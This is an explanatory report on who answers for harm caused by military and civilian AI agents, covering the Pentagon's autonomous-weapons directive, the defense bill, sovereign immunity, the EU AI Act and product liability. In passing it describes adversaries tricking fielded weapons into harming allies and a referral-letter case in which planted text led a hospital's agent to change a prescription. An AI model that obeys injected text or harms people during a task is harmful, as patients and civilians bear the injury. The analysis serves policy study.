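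### An overdue rewrite and an unfinished bill

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The department may have issued an update without releasing it, but outsiders can still consult only the 2023 text.

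The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. It does not name anyone responsible for a mistaken strike, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also orders a policy on AI in national security systems that should match the civilian rules where appropriate. If the Pentagon matched those rules closely, military AI agents could be subject to some of the testing and oversight now required of civilian agencies.

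Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect US troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also said that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming an ally, in the hope that the host country would expel US forces. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments and earlier led the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but said Congress could usefully put human decision-making into law.

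Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records could help investigators tell an attack from an error, which the Patriot investigators often lacked the data to do. But the Pentagon office that would check whether weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

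The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It includes standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. It also includes a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Such compromises often weaken or drop what one committee approved. The Senate committee's supervision, logging and repository rules remain proposals until a final bill becomes law, so no military unit has to follow them yet.

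The Pentagon is building a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons. An internal memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing the command's first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations. The memo suggests that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. A single commander could make it clearer who answers for these weapons. But the command's stated mission is to build and supply unmanned systems rapidly, so it may face pressure to accept weaker checks.

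### Commanders, victims and the UN talks

Under command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which an AI agent cannot do. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the commander's own conduct, such as launching a weapon known to be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, was criminal. Carelessness alone is usually not a war crime, though US military law can punish it as dereliction of duty.

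Just Security gives an example in which even the commander's decision is hard to identify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and their attacks violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target is responsible for those attacks.

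The definitions also leave out some software. A tool that recommends targets for a person to approve may not count as a weapon, even if people approve almost everything it recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more of the decision under review, but the Pentagon would need to decide which of its many data tools are part of a weapon.

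Civilian victims are unlikely to win lawsuits in US courts. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both (*Koohi v. United States*), because the law bars suits over combat activities. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families as part of a settlement with Iran. A state can be responsible under international law even when victims cannot sue, but the victims then depend on their own government to pursue the claim.

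Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 the UN called for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. According to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress by July 2026 but had not met their main goals, partly because countries disagreed about definitions. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. A growing number of countries want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and no treaty specific to them binds the United States.

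### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

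Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. A developer also has the best information about how often its model fails. "Any lawful use" may permit a lot when few laws specifically address autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own policy.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, should decide how to use military equipment within the law. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and troops could die if a company withdrew a system during an operation. The White House adopted this position in its June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops rely on.

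This requirement improves security because an attacker who took over a supplier's remote controls could also disable the systems. However, it forces a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault to persuade the government to act. The Pentagon's argument is strongest against a shutdown in the middle of an operation and weaker against a company that states its limits before signing a contract, because the government can then buy from someone else. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting the limits itself, which would give them democratic authority and make them harder to change than an internal directive.

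### Rules for US civilian agencies

The White House budget office (OMB) sets the main rules for AI in civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires safeguards for uses labelled high-impact. An agency must assess the likely effects of such a system before using it, test and monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by the system's decisions should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate.

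An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Oversight does not have to happen before each action, so an agency could let an AI agent suspend a benefit and offer the claimant a review afterwards.

The memorandum leaves incident reporting largely to other rules. Under federal information-security law, agencies must notify Congress of a major security incident within seven days. A leak of tax records could qualify, but a faulty agent that wrongly suspended thousands of payments might not, because no one had broken into anything, even if the suspensions harmed claimants more than a leak would.

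### Suing a government or its contractor

A person wrongly denied a federal benefit can usually appeal and may recover the missing payments. Compensation for the harm that followed, such as an eviction, is much harder to get. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government only where it has consented.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many injuries caused by careless federal employees, but it makes an exception for decisions that involve judgement based on public policy. Courts would probably treat an agency's choice to adopt an AI agent, or to spend less on reviewers, as such a decision. The Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that the exception does not apply when an employee ignores a specific mandatory instruction. A precise rule, such as one requiring a pharmacist to approve every dose change, could therefore help an injured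 person more than a general duty to provide "suitable" oversight. The claimant would still have to show that state law would make a private person liable for the same conduct.

The act also excludes claims that arise from combat or in foreign countries. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces and their families generally cannot sue the government over service members' injuries connected to their service. The family of Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by Patriot missiles, would have had little chance of winning such a case.

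States have their own immunity rules. Claimants in Michigan could pursue damages over the MiDAS fraud software partly because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek money for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Other states may not allow such a claim.

Victims might sue the company that supplied the system instead, but military contractors have a defence of their own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets these conditions:

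1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A supplier of AI agents may find the first condition difficult to meet. The government can approve the exact shape of a hatch, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, and a contract may specify little more than the tasks the model should perform. The third condition is easier to meet if the developer has disclosed how often attacks on its model succeed. If the defence succeeds, the victim may be unable to recover damages from either party, because the contractor followed the government's specifications and the government is immune.

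### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a benefits office would not comply if it appointed a clerk with no power to refuse the software's decisions.

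The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, and the user must inform the provider. Authorities can fine those who break the rules. Victims can complain under the Act but must seek compensation under other laws.

Few institutions have to meet these oversight duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same language model could therefore be part of a regulated system in a hospital and an exempt one in a military headquarters.

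### Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

Victims have more ways to sue in health care. In a US malpractice case, the patient must show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional and that this caused the injury. A doctor who signs an agent's draft without noticing an obvious overdose would probably be liable. A case against a nurse whose screen hid the old dose would be harder to win, because a careful nurse might also have missed the error.

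Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, though often not for that of independent doctors who practise there. They can also be liable for their own failures, such as unsafe staffing or poorly chosen equipment. In the referral-letter case, the patient could argue that the hospital was negligent to let outside text change prescriptions and to leave the nurse with forty waiting requests. Expert witnesses could cite the published warnings about prompt injection to show what a careful hospital should have known. At a Veterans Affairs hospital, the patient would normally have to sue the US government instead of the clinician.

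The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that issues prescriptions before a clinician sees them would probably not qualify for that exemption. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer within ten working days. A general-purpose chat tool that drafts notes may not count as a device, so an error in one of its notes might not have to be reported under either rule.

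FDA approval can also limit lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through less demanding reviews, which generally block fewer claims.

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective product, sometimes without proving carelessness. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. The distinction matters for an AI agent because a patient may find it easier to show that the agent was unsafe than to show which engineer was careless. The maker might reply that the hospital misconfigured a sound product, as the integrator's permissions in the referral-letter case suggest. Each defendant would then have a reason to produce evidence against the others, which could help the patient, though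 the patient would have to pay experts to interpret it.

### Responsibility in Utah's pilots

In Utah's pilots, more of the responsibility stays with identifiable people, such as the physician whose licence covers the Nolla app's acne prescriptions. Doctronic, which runs the renewal pilot, took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, though it does not establish who was at fault.

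The pilots' agreements relax particular state rules, but they do not by themselves bar a patient's ordinary negligence claim or settle whether the FDA should treat the software as a device. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a company accused of violating the state's consumer-protection laws also cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

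The named physician's legal position becomes less clear as supervision loosens. While physicians still approve every prescription, a patient could ask a court to decide whether they did so carefully. Once physicians check only a sample, a patient harmed by an unchecked prescription would probably have to argue that the physician or the company was careless to let the app work that way. The company would surely argue in its defence that the state approved the arrangement.

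### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settled the argument about whether software is a product. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while manufacturers of older products remain subject to the previous rules.

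An injured person must prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding this. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply security updates within their control.

Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as technical records of what an agent read. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would partly correct the disadvantage victims face when the institution or its supplier holds the only records.

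Under these rules, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim merely because someone else contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a weakness in the product. In the referral-letter case, a European patient could therefore recover full compensation from the agent's manufacturer even if nobody caught the attacker, but would have to show that the agent's vulnerability to the planted text was a defect. The directive also lets companies escape liability for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed when they controlled the product, so the manufacturer might argue that no current model resists every injection. That defence would be weak because specialists had known about prompt injection for years.

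The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a person who lost income because an agent wrongly suspended a benefit could not claim under it. That person would have to rely on national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI.

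### Duties and gaps by sector

| Sector | Who must supervise | Who must report an incident | Who can be sued | Where no one clearly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | Commanders and operators, using "appropriate" judgment; the weapons directive excludes cyber agents | The Pentagon tells Congress about waivers and some cyber operations; the Senate committee's incident repository is only a proposal | Rarely the government; contractors have strong defences | A hacking agent spreads to a civilian network, or an enemy tricks a carefully tested weapon |
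| US civilian agencies | The agency, for uses it labels high-impact | The agency, for major security incidents | The government, with broad exceptions; sometimes the supplier | An agent causes financial harm through a policy choice that immunity protects |
| EU public bodies | Trained staff with authority to intervene, from December 2027 for most high-risk uses | The provider, from the same date, with information from the user | Public bodies under national law; manufacturers for injury or damage | A person suffers a financial loss and cannot prove fault |
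| US health care | Clinicians and hospitals; in Utah's pilots, physicians whose role shrinks in stages | Device manufacturers and hospitals, if the software counts as a device | Clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers | Every party took reasonable care, or a chat tool's error leaves no record |
| EU health care | Clinicians and hospitals under national law; AI Act duties for many devices from August 2028 | Manufacturers, under medical-device rules | Hospitals and clinicians under national law; manufacturers without proof of carelessness | The agent was not defective and no one was careless |
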